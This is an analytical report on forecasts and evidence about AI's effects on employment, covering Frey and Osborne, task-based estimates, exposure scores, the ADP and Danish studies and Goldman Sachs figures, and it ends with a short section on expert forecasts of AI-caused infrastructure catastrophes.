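A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. The conversion pushes most occupations toward 0% or 100%. The result can also differ from the label assigned at the workshop. For example, surveyors were labelled 1 but came out at 38%.

Frey and Osborne tested the classifier 100 times, each time training it on half of the 70 labels and having it predict the other half. Given one occupation labelled automatable and one labelled not automatable, it ranked the first higher about 89% of the time. This is good agreement, but only with the workshop's opinions, because nobody had a set of fully automated occupations to compare the predictions with.

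Finally, they called any occupation with a probability above 0.7 "high risk" and calculated that these occupations made up 47% of US employment. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, found that the share would be 64% with a cutoff of 0.5 and 31% with a cutoff of 0.9.

### What the number meant

Frey and Osborne wrote that machines could potentially take over these occupations "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two." They made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated", since that would depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance. The 47% figure is therefore a forecast of what machines could do, with no firm date, and it doesn't account for new jobs.

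Journalists and academics left out much of this when they reported on the study. A 2017 Guardian headline, one of several that Wolters (2020) collects in *Robots, Automation, and Employment*, read "Robots will destroy our jobs – and we're not ready for it". The abstract of *The Future of Employment Revisited* (Stephany and Lorenz, 2021) describes the original study as estimating that half of US employment "will be automated" within 20 years. Frey and Osborne are partly to blame, because they also suggested reading the probabilities as a rough timeline, with high-scoring occupations automated "relatively soon".

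Another much-quoted number, 800 million jobs lost worldwide by 2030, was the top of a range that began at 10 million. It came from the consulting firm McKinsey, which did try to forecast adoption. According to Wolters, McKinsey estimated when machines would have each ability, how long a product would take to develop and when it would cost less than a worker. It then assumed, based on past technologies such as airbags and dishwashers, that half of the potential users would adopt the product within 5 to 16 years. Every step added uncertainty, and the range was so wide that hardly any outcome could contradict it.

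The labels themselves can be disputed. Coelli and Borland point out that an accountant's tasks in O\*NET include interviewing staff and advising managers, which makes the label of 1 hard to defend. The labels also assume that the relevant data is available, which is a large assumption because finding information is a big part of many skilled jobs. Wolters objects to some of the results too, such as the scores of 18% for airline pilots and 93% for industrial truck operators, because autopilots already did nearly all the flying on a typical trip.

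A deeper problem is that the results contradict the theory behind one of the nine ratings. Frey and Osborne's high-risk occupations needed more manual dexterity on average than their low-risk ones (36 against 22), although a need for dexterity was supposed to make a job harder to automate. The classifier had learned this pattern from the workshop's labels, which tended to mark manual jobs as automatable.

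The forecast did less well on creative work. Frey and Osborne thought machines were unlikely to replace creative occupations in the coming decades, and put the probability of automation at 0.047 for mathematicians and 0.038 for writers. AI has since proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations. Mathematicians still have jobs, so the low probability may still prove right, but the reason given for it has proved wrong.

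### Why counting tasks gives 9%

Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) argued in *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries* that machines replace tasks but seldom whole occupations. They used a survey in which workers reported what they did at work. One bookkeeper may spend the day entering figures while another spends half of it with clients. Frey and Osborne gave both the same probability of automation, whereas Arntz and colleagues estimated one for each worker. They found that on average 9% of jobs were at high risk across 21 rich countries, ranging from 6% in South Korea to 12% in Austria. The US figure was also 9%.

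A later paper, *Revisiting the Risk of Automation* (Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn-Weilage, 2017), found that allowing for differences among workers in the same occupation, with everything else held constant, cut the American figure from 38% to 9%. The paper's explanation is that most workers in occupations supposedly at high risk also do tasks that are hard to automate, often face-to-face work.

Arntz and colleagues estimated each worker's probability from how the tasks people reported were related to Frey and Osborne's scores. The 9% therefore depends on the workshop's 70 labels, so it is a less independent check than it appears.

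Coelli and Borland also doubt that variety within occupations explains the drop. The survey sorted workers into only 39 broad groups and asked about a fixed set of tasks, so it could not distinguish occupations as sharply as the original ratings did. This loss of detail by itself lowers the number of workers classed as high risk. Suppose 48 workers in 100 have a true probability of 0.9 and the other 52 have 0.1. With a cutoff of 0.7, 48 workers are classed as high risk. If poor data change the estimates to 0.65 for the first group and 0.33 for the second, the average probability stays at 0.48 but nobody is classed as high risk. Stephany and Lorenz similarly conclude, from a study of Austrian jobs, that the choice of statistical model explains much of the spread in published estimates, and more of it than allowing for workers' tasks does.

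The argument about tasks is still sound, since few technologies replace every part of a job. But the 9% estimate is not a well-measured correction of the 47% estimate, because both depend on an arbitrary cutoff for which workers to count.

### A five-year test

Frey and Osborne's scores are old enough to compare with what has happened since. Coelli and Borland examined how US employment changed from 2013 to 2018 in 701 of the occupations, to test whether those with higher scores did worse than the rest. They did not expect 47% of jobs to disappear, because Frey and Osborne had not forecast that.

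Employment grew slightly more slowly in the high-risk occupations, by about 7.4% compared with 10.9% elsewhere, but chance could explain the gap. The full range of scores predicted growth better than the high-risk label did. Growth was about 6.6 percentage points lower at a probability of 1 than at 0, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference.

But an older, simpler method was a better guide than Frey and Osborne's scores to which occupations would struggle from 2013 to 2018. Since 2003, many economists have sorted jobs by whether the work is routine and whether it is manual or mental. Over those five years, employment in routine mental jobs, mostly office and sales work, grew by about 1%, while the other three groups grew by 11–12%. This classification alone accounted for 8.2% of the variation in growth among occupations. Frey and Osborne's scores alone accounted for 2.4%, and adding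 them to the older classification raised the total only to 8.4%. One occupation they rated as high-risk, personal care aides, nearly doubled in size.

Five years is a short test for a forecast with a horizon of one or two decades, between 2023 and 2033. Machines that companies had barely begun to sell in 2013 could not have displaced many people by 2018. The economy also grew steadily in those years, and firms tend to automate more in recessions. Since even the better method left more than 90% of the variation unexplained, other influences on employment would have hidden a modest effect of new technology. The test shows that the scores added nothing useful at short range, but it can't show whether they will look better by 2033.

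### Exposure to language models

Language models changed which tasks seemed automatable. Frey and Osborne had expected computers to replace mainly low-paid workers. In 2023 Eloundou and colleagues reviewed the O\*NET tasks again and counted a task as exposed if a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality. They measured an occupation's exposure as the share of its tasks that met this test. By this measure, jobs made up of writing and analysis are among the most exposed, including some that had looked safest ten years earlier.

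A task can count as exposed even if a person still does half of it, so exposure covers help as well as replacement. The score is also a poor guide to how much of a working day is exposed, because it weights tasks by whether O\*NET calls them core or supplemental, not by how long they take. *Estimating Time Spent on Work Tasks* (Hatgis-Kessell, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of massage therapists. Language models could help with 44% of their tasks, such as writing treatment plans and keeping records, but those tasks take up only about 16% of their hours, and massage takes up the rest.

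Weighting tasks by time changed 11 of the 25 most exposed occupations and moved the top of the list from clerical toward analytical work. It lowered estimated exposure for most occupations and raised it for those already highly exposed. The time estimates are uncertain because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had a language model judge which of two tasks takes longer, though they compared the results with workers' answers for several occupations. A government that used the unweighted list to choose whom to retrain could easily pick the wrong people.

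Lee also argues that the link between exposure and employment will probably shift as AI improves. A relationship measured with the chatbots of 2023 may not hold for agents that can carry out a whole sequence of tasks. Firms also choose when to adopt AI, and a shortage of workers is one reason to do so. AI could therefore spread quickly through an exposed occupation that has too few workers, without anyone losing a job.

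### From exposed tasks to economic growth

Economists have used exposure scores to estimate how much AI will raise productivity, and their estimates differ by a factor of up to about twenty. Karger and colleagues contrast Daron Acemoglu's estimate of 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year with Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel's estimate of 0.5 to 1.3 points. Both estimates start from the work of Eloundou and colleagues.

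The calculation multiplies three quantities:

gain = share of tasks exposed × share of those worth automating × average cost saving

Acemoglu treated roughly 20% of tasks, weighted by value, as exposed to AI. He assumed that firms would find it profitable to automate about 23% of those within ten years, cutting the cost of those tasks by about 15%. The product is 0.2 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7% over the decade and 0.07% a year.

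Moderate changes to several inputs can together produce a much larger estimate. If 40% of tasks are exposed, half of those are worth automating and the saving on them is 25%, the gain is 5% over ten years, or about 0.5% a year. If the inputs rise to 65%, two-thirds and 30%, the gain is 13%. These inputs are illustrative, but Aghion and Bunel reach their higher figures in the same way. They count more of the tasks that GPT-4 could do with added software, and they assume that firms would profit from automating more of them.

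The middle quantity is the hardest to defend. Acemoglu took his 23% from a study of computer vision, where firms often have to pay for a custom-built system. A language model available through an ordinary subscription might be worth using for far more tasks. But the MIT researcher Neil Thompson argues in Goldman Sachs' *How will AI impact the labor market* that a system may need access to private records before it can do a simple job in a doctor's office, and that making it accurate enough can cost more than it saves. Large businesses can spread that cost over more work than small ones.

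All these estimates also describe AI roughly as it stood in 2023 or 2024. Acemoglu judged that most exposed tasks either had little value or were ones AI could not yet do reliably. The judgment about reliability was reasonable then but becomes weaker as models improve. Even so, faster progress on exposed tasks might not raise growth proportionally. Another estimate that Karger and colleagues cite, 0.25 to 0.6 points a year, accounts for industries that AI barely affects, which slow overall growth because they take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper.

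### What workers think of AI's work

Researchers can have AI try a task instead of judging from a description whether it could do it. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) gave 41 language models realistic examples of more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks. People with experience of the work scored the results from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A 7 meant the manager could use the result without changes, though it only just met the requirements. An 8 meant the result was as good as an average worker's, and a 9 meant it was better.

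Across all the models, 60% of the results scored at least 7, about 50% at least 8, and 27% scored 9. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025. The failure rate was halving every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If a failure rate of 30% in late 2025 halves every two and a half years, it falls to about 9% by early 2030. Mertens and colleagues project success rates of 88–97% by 2030 at the minimum standard, depending on the length of the task, and 78–91% for work better than an average employee's.

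Mertens and colleagues found that AI's success rate was only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks ten times as long, whereas on METR's software tasks AI goes from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing over a much narrower range of task lengths. Mertens and colleagues conclude that AI is improving gradually at almost all the tasks in their sample, so workers should be able to anticipate the changes.

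The flat curve also makes time horizons a poor summary of this kind of work, because a modest gain in success rate appears as very rapid growth in task length. On such a curve, rising from 60% to 70% in 15 months is equivalent to holding the success rate at 60% while tasks get about 43 times longer. That is more than five doublings, or one about every 2.7 months.

Mertens and colleagues describe their projection as an upper bound, because computing power and better methods may become harder to obtain. That description now looks doubtful, because their data end in the third quarter of 2025 and AI progress has since sped up by several measures.

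A larger limitation is that the success rate covers only tasks with a substantial written part where GPT-4 had judged that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate of any field, at 69%, but a mechanic spends most of the day on work that the study left out. The evaluators also rated results on a screen and didn't face the consequences of using them. Even at a 95% success rate, a worker who gives AI 20 tasks a week gets back, on average, one unusable result. Someone has to find it, which saves the employer no time if checking all 20 takes as long as doing them.

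### One occupation, seven automated tasks

In a hypothetical occupation, 1,000 people prepare small legal documents, such as wills and leases. Each document takes ten one-hour tasks, and each person works 40 hours a week, so together they produce 4,000 documents a week. AI then takes over seven of the tasks at almost no cost, leaving three hours of human work per document.

If customers want no more documents than before, 300 people can do the work. But the price should fall too, and cheaper documents attract people who used to go without. How many more they buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If labor is the only cost and the price falls by 70%, an elasticity of *e* leaves

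workers = 1,000 × 0.3^(1 − *e*)

| Elasticity | Documents a week | Workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 300 |
| 0.5 | 7,300 | 548 |
| 1 | 13,300 | 1,000 |
| 1.5 | 24,300 | 1,826 |

The occupation's exposure is 70% in every row. Frey and Osborne's workshop would also have given it a 0 in every row, because three of its tasks still need a person. Yet 700 people lose their jobs in the first row, so labeling whole occupations can miss displacement as well as exaggerate it.

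Real occupations are more complicated than this example. If wages make up only half the price of a document, automating the seven tasks lowers the price by just 35%, and demand has to respond much more strongly (an elasticity of about 2.8) to keep all 1,000 people at work. If somebody has to spend an hour checking what the AI has produced, the figure in the first row becomes 400 workers. If the seven tasks took up only a fifth of the time, as with the massage therapists' paperwork, 800 people would keep their jobs even with no extra demand. Demand may also respond strongly to the first price cut but less to later ones, since most people need only one will.

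The effect on jobs and pay also depends on which seven tasks the AI takes over. In the Goldman Sachs discussion, Thompson describes his work with the economist David Autor on what happens when machines take over the most or least skilled part of a job. Satellite navigation removed the hardest part of driving a taxi, knowing the streets. Many more people could then do the job, so pay fell and the number of drivers rose. Spell-checkers removed the easiest part of proofreading, which left fewer proofreaders doing more difficult work for better pay. Similarly, the occupation could grow and become badly paid if AI drafts the wills and leaves people to collect signatures, while fewer people might earn more if AI does the filing and leaves them the legal advice.

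### Goldman Sachs and one worker in eleven

Forecasters can't work out demand for every occupation, so Joseph Briggs, an economist at the investment bank Goldman Sachs, uses history to estimate a total for the whole economy. He assumes that AI will eventually raise productivity by 15%, then applies the past relationship between productivity gains from technology and the number of workers displaced. In October 2026, he estimated that up to 9% of workers could be displaced, with slower hiring reducing employment by another 3% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

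Briggs and his colleague Sarah Dong had separately estimated that AI could automate 25% of all work hours, according to Fortune (2026). The 9% is instead the share of workers who would have to find other work, which Briggs put at 15 million people over a transition of about ten years. He expects new jobs to absorb them eventually, because new jobs have always absorbed displaced workers before.

In August 2025, Briggs and Dong put the estimate at 6–7%, with a range of 3% to 14%. The newer estimate is 9%, well inside that range. Both assume a 15% productivity gain from AI, so the increase must come from a different view of how many workers a given gain displaces.

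The job-loss forecast therefore depends on the 15% productivity gain. Briggs's numbers imply that each percentage point of productivity gain displaces about 0.6% of workers. At that rate, Acemoglu's estimated gain of 0.7% over a decade would displace about 0.4% of workers, and Aghion and Bunel's estimated gains would displace 3–8%. The comparison is rough because the economists don't all measure productivity in the same way.

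Acemoglu would probably reject the fixed rate. In the same Goldman Sachs discussion, he expected net job losses of less than 2–4% within five years, and larger losses over 10 to 15 years if companies keep building AI to replace workers instead of helping them. He thinks AI could displace many people while doing little for productivity. Past technologies would then be a poor guide, and Briggs's method cannot detect this.

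If 15 million workers were displaced evenly over ten years, 1.5 million would lose their jobs each year. The economy already destroys about 29 million jobs a year and creates about 30 million. Briggs thinks that with losses at that pace, the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point in any year, but he doubts that the losses will be so even. In the United States, the share of people in routine jobs held steady while the economy grew, but dropped in the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020. Across 25 occupations that technology had disrupted, employment fell by an extra 4% over five years for each percentage point that national unemployment rose. If half of the 15 million lost their jobs in a two-year recession, that would be 3.75 million a year, in addition to the people the recession would have put out of work anyway.

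Briggs's forecast is harder to test because he expects little displacement while the economy is healthy. Steady employment during an expansion is therefore not evidence for or against his 9% figure.

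## What employment data show so far

Unlike Joseph Briggs's forecast, Dario Amodei's has a deadline. The Anthropic chief executive warned in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on May 28, 2025, that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% in the next one to five years.

### A forecast that comes due in 2030

Amodei's five-year window ends in May 2030, but his wording will make the forecast hard to judge even then. He said "could" without giving a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score. No official statistic counts entry-level white-collar jobs. Amodei also hoped the warning would push the government and other AI companies to prepare, so it may partly prevent the job losses it describes.

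US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, a year and a half after the interview, according to Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026). At 10%, about 10 million more people would be out of work. Unemployment has risen that fast before, doubling from 5% to 10% in less than two years from the end of 2007 and passing 14% within weeks in 2020.

Since monthly records began in 1948, the unemployment rate has reached 10% in three episodes: 1982–83, 2009 and 2020. At that frequency, the chance of another in any three and a half years is about 12%, which is a reasonable estimate for the unemployment part of the forecast before taking any view about AI. A rate of 10% would not by itself show that AI was the cause.

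November's 4.0% unemployment rate makes the job market look somewhat healthier than it is. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that employers cut 6,000 jobs that month, and that unemployment fell only because people left the labor force, which has shrunk by 1 million in a year. But counting that whole million as unemployed would raise the rate only to about 4.6%. Net immigration is also close to zero, so the economy needs few new jobs to keep unemployment steady.

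Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the US labor market. The evidence, described in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026), was that unemployment had not risen among people whose jobs contain many tasks that Claude automates, compared with people in less exposed jobs. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

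The word "wrong" in that headline is premature, because McCrory's forecast runs to July 2027 and Amodei's to May 2030. Both could be right if unemployment rises late in those periods. Amodei has also changed his emphasis several times. In May 2026 he suggested that when AI automates 90% of a job, people do the remaining 10% and become about ten times as productive. A month later he said that lasting job loss might be "an intrinsic property of the technology".

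McCrory's comparison probably misses graduates who have never had a job. US surveys classify unemployed people by their last job, so these graduates do not count toward any occupation's unemployment rate. If companies respond to AI by hiring fewer beginners instead of dismissing staff, the damage will show up mainly in hiring, which is where Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, suggest looking for it.

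### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known study of early-career workers is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from the payroll company ADP, which cover 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month at a fixed set of firms. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to language models, mainly using scores from Eloundou and colleagues, and tracks employment in each group by age.

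Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was about 19% lower (1 − 0.89/1.10) than if it had grown as much as in the other three groups. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

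The first version of the study, from August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, and a later version reported 16%. Both figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for other changes at each firm. The new 19% figure uses a simpler measure, which already showed a 15% gap in July 2025, so comparing it with the earlier figures exaggerates how fast the gap has grown.

Nearly all of the gap comes from reduced hiring. Young workers in exposed occupations were leaving or losing their jobs less often than before, whereas mass layoffs would have pushed that rate up. Employment losses were greatest in occupations where people mostly use Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it as an assistant. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience.

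These figures are the nearest available check on the first half of Amodei's warning. If the 11% fall over 43 months continued at the same pace, the total decline would reach about 22% by May 2030. Losing half of entry-level office jobs by then would require a much faster decline.

### What other causes would predict

Rising interest rates do not seem to explain why employment has grown more slowly for young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, but higher rates should most hurt occupations that depend heavily on borrowing, such as construction, which has little exposure to AI. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations still trailed that in the least exposed fifth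 by about 18 percentage points, the same as without the adjustment.

That adjustment is imperfect. The sensitivity measure comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on a software company or a bank. Rates may also still be holding back hiring in general. CBS News' *U.S. labor market unexpectedly shed 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes employers struggling with high interest rates and inflation.

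Interest rates and AI may both have affected employment in Sweden. In a study by Lodefalk and colleagues (2026), job advertisements began to fall when the central bank raised rates in April 2022, too early for ChatGPT to be the cause. But within the same employers, the number of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 5.5% by early 2025, while the number over 50 had risen by 1.3%. Higher interest rates could explain the drop in advertisements, but they don't easily explain the difference between age groups.

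Another possible cause is over-hiring during the pandemic. If so, employment should have stopped falling once firms had shed the extra staff, and technology companies should account for most of the decline. Young people's employment in the most exposed occupations did rise by about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed ones by mid-2020, because office work suffered less in the lockdowns. That gain had disappeared by November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, but relative employment then fell by about another 17 points. Excluding technology firms or computer occupations makes little difference to the result. Over-hiring may therefore explain the decline before ChatGPT's release, but it does not explain the later decline well.

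Education is harder to rule out as an explanation. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation cuts the gap from 18 points to 9, but these data can't show whether the lower figure is closer to AI's effect. It would be if the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates. If AI is replacing the knowledge that colleges teach, however, the adjustment removes part of the effect it is supposed to isolate.

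The ADP firms are also larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 points in the ADP data but 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. In professional, information and financial services, the gaps were nearly the same, at 23 and 21 points. Most of the difference between the two sources came from education, health care and public administration. The evidence for a decline in employment among young office workers is therefore fairly good, but the 19% figure should not be applied to the whole economy.

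### Danish firms with and without AI

If AI were reducing the number of entry-level jobs, the largest cuts should be at the firms that use it. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) checked this in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* using Denmark's monthly records of every employee's job, hours and pay. In late 2024 they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software developers, journalists and customer support staff, and linked the answers to those records.

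One study compared people who used chatbots with similar people who did not, before and after November 2022, and made the same comparison between workplaces that encouraged chatbots and those that did not. By the end of 2024, the average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the study could rule out effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for people who used chatbots every day and for those who reported saving more than an hour a day.

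Early-career workers' share of employment also fell in several exposed occupations in Denmark, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than elsewhere. The share fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from around 8%. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, and the largest effect consistent with the data was a third of a percentage point at each. Encouraging chatbots could therefore account for at most 0.43 × 0.33 ≈ 0.14 points, less than a quarter of the decline.

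This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the fall in entry-level jobs, because it compares actual AI users instead of occupations that might use it. But the data end in December 2024, when most people were using chatbots to answer questions and draft text, and agents that could carry out long tasks were rare. The comparison would also miss a hiring freeze by firms that had not adopted AI but expected it to do the work soon. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such freezes and the wider economy as possible causes of the decline.

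American data, by contrast, provide weak evidence that AI is reducing employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of young people in AI-exposed occupations fell most in the states where people use Claude most. But those states differ from the rest in many other ways, including how many technology companies they have.

### Why national totals hardly move

Workers aged 22 to 25 made up less than a tenth of the ADP study's sample, and about 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, the loss would be at most about 1% of jobs (0.19 × 0.57 × 0.1). Many of the people affected will have found other work or stayed in education, so the effect on unemployment should be smaller.

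An effect of that size would be hard to see in the Yale Budget Lab's measure of the occupational mix, which is the share of workers who would have to change occupation to restore the mix of an earlier date. If clerks fall from 10% to 7% of all workers and other occupations absorb the difference, the measure rises by 3 points. According to a summary by Stan Ventures, the mix shifted by about 7 points between 1996 and 2002, as the internet spread, and in the first years after ChatGPT's release it shifted only about one point more than in the comparable internet period.

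Yale Budget Lab's *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) also finds that the slightly faster change began before AI was common at work, and that exposure to AI showed no relationship with employment or unemployment. EconoTimes's *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October 2026 update again found no clear link. This is good evidence that job losses on the scale Amodei described have not happened so far. It can't rule out a decline in employment among beginners, because replacing a departing young programmer with an older one leaves the occupational mix unchanged.

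Two studies of American graduates seem to conflict in a similar way. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% among new graduates with the majors most exposed to AI. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) found no significant rise in unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 compared with older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but were not looking for one did not change this result.

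The Census paper looks separately at the majors most likely to suffer, while the main comparison in Fairlie and Wu combines all recent graduates. Unemployment rates also miss the income lost when, for example, a computer science graduate takes a job in a shop. The Census paper attributes part of the fall in earnings to graduates moving into lower-paying industries.

### Call centers

Call center work should show displacement early because chatbots answer routine questions well. The workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) reports in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that worldwide call center employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak. The decline followed more than ten years of growth, began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call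 center jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

The industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of the world's main locations for call center work. The country's industry association reported about 60,000 additional workers in 2025, according to *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (The Straits Times, 2026). The association has an interest in reporting growth, and its figure includes firms that do other office work for foreign clients, such as accounting. Even if call center jobs alone grew there, the worldwide total could still fall, because a company might close a call center in Ohio, give half its calls to a chatbot and send the rest to Manila.

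If so, Philippine growth comes partly from the same cost-cutting that reduces jobs elsewhere, and it could end when chatbots can handle the remaining calls. AI may not be the only cause of the worldwide fall, because companies have been moving customers to websites and apps for years. A 5.3% decline is also modest for work that suits chatbots so well.

### Electric motors and the case for slow change

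The usual explanation for these modest effects is that organizations change slowly, even when the technology is good. The economist Paul David explained in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990) why electricity took decades to raise American factories' output. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried power to every machine. The big gains came in the 1920s, after factories had fitted machines with their own motors and rearranged the floor to suit the work.

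Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a similar argument about AI in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on capability. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, a company would have to redesign a job around the checkable parts before AI could save much labor.

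The Danish survey suggests this process was still at an early stage in 2024. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, provided their own chatbots and trained people to use them, 93% of workers had tried one at work but only 28% used one every day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some had taken on new ones, such as checking AI output. Humlum and Vestergaard think employers were reorganizing work instead of cutting it, much as they did in the early years of other major technologies.

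The weakness of this explanation is that any year without job losses fits it. The Danish results also count slightly against it. If slow reorganization were the only thing holding back AI's effects, the workplaces that had gone furthest should have shown at least small changes in employment, but they showed none. Perhaps handing out chatbots and training is still closer to adding a new tool than to reorganizing the work.

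### Faster agents, or layoffs that wait

One reply is that companies need to rebuild much less to use software agents than they did to use electric motors. An agent can use the email, databases and programs that employees already use, and a company can add a thousand more agents in an afternoon. *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (Chicago Booth Review, 2026) reports that generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Amodei told Axios that companies might move from using AI as an assistant to having it do the job in "as little as a couple of years or less".

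Fast adoption may not lead to fast displacement. Many Danish workers had tried a chatbot but did not use one daily. McCrory also notes that there is no occupation in the O\*NET database for which Claude handles every task, and that people who know a subject well get better results from Claude and recover more easily from its mistakes. But Claude's abilities are improving, and an agent that could do most of a job and catch its own errors would weaken both of McCrory's points.

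The other reply, which Briggs shares, is that most layoffs will not happen until a recession. His Goldman Sachs colleagues David Mericle and Pierfrancesco Mei made the same argument in October 2025, noting that companies use recessions to lay off people in less productive areas. After the dot-com bust of the early 2000s, output recovered well before employment did.

However, the historical effect was fairly small. Lichtenberg reports that in Briggs's industry data, a productivity gain from technology raised unemployment by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points more when the national rate was already rising. For Amodei's forecast to come true, unemployment would have to rise by six points. AI could have a larger effect than past technologies, but the record of earlier recessions is not evidence that it will.

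### Data that could settle it

Repeating the Danish study with data from 2026 and 2027 would help most. If slow reorganization is the explanation, firms that have rebuilt their work around AI agents should already need fewer people for the same amount of exposed work than similar firms that have not. If they need just as many, mass displacement won't follow when other firms reorganize too. The study would have to track output as well as staff, because a firm that becomes more efficient may win customers and hire.

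A rise in layoffs during a period of growth would support the view that AI agents spread fast. The ADP data show no such rise so far, although Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence from California of more layoffs among college-educated workers in jobs exposed to AI. If hiring has slowed only because firms expect AI to improve, hiring of beginners should recover wherever AI falls short of those expectations.

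Researchers can test the recession theory only in a recession, and even then the result could mislead, because hiring freezes always hurt beginners. They would have to compare AI-exposed occupations with others that normally shrink by the same amount in a downturn, then see whether the jobs return when output recovers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks employment by age and AI exposure every month, so it could quickly show a sudden change. But the ADP records in the study start in 2018, and the only recession since then was the pandemic, which hit restaurants and shops much harder than offices. To compare with a normal recession, researchers will have to use older government surveys, which have too few young workers in each occupation to give precise answers.

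## Forecasts and risk models of AI damage to infrastructure

Disasters caused by AI have been too rare to compile statistics like the monthly employment figures. Forecasts of damage to power grids, hospitals or payment systems therefore rely on expert judgment and on models that split an attack into parts and estimate each one.

### Fifty deaths or $100 billion

In mid-2026, the median forecast for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62% among LEAP's experts and 70% among its superforecasters. The public put the chance at 35%. The Forecasting Research Institute also asked when the event would come if it happened at all, and experts and superforecasters both gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2031 and a 50% chance that it would be by 2035.

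For experts, this implies an overall chance of 0.62 × 0.5 = 31% by 2035 and about 16% by 2031. These figures are rough because they come from multiplying the medians of separate answers. They imply a yearly chance of a little under 4% until 2035 and about the same from then until 2050. That rate is surprisingly steady, given how much more capable and widespread AI should be by the 2040s. The experts may expect safeguards to improve just as fast, or they may not have compared their answers for different years.

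Much of the 62% probably comes from the low death threshold. One airliner crash would meet it, and so would a dosing error that AI repeated across several hospitals. The rule treats 50 deaths as equivalent to $100 billion, or $2 billion per death, although American regulators typically value preventing a death at a little over $10 million. By contrast, the AI company xAI counts misuse as catastrophic above 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, which is $10 million per death, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

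If events ten times as deadly are ten times as rare, a 62% chance of an event that kills 50 people implies a 9% chance of one that kills 500 and a 1% chance of one that kills 5,000. If events are only three times as rare for each tenfold increase in deaths, those chances are 28% and 10%. There have been too few AI disasters to know which pattern is closer. The median LEAP expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population by 2050 at 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

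Panelists most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, but they also expected it from military systems, transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. If infrastructure errors and cyberattacks made up half of the expected events, the chance of at least one such event by 2050 would be about 38%. The question also leaves out harm that AI prevents. Even if AI ran a power grid with fewer failures than human operators, a single fatal failure would resolve the question as "yes".

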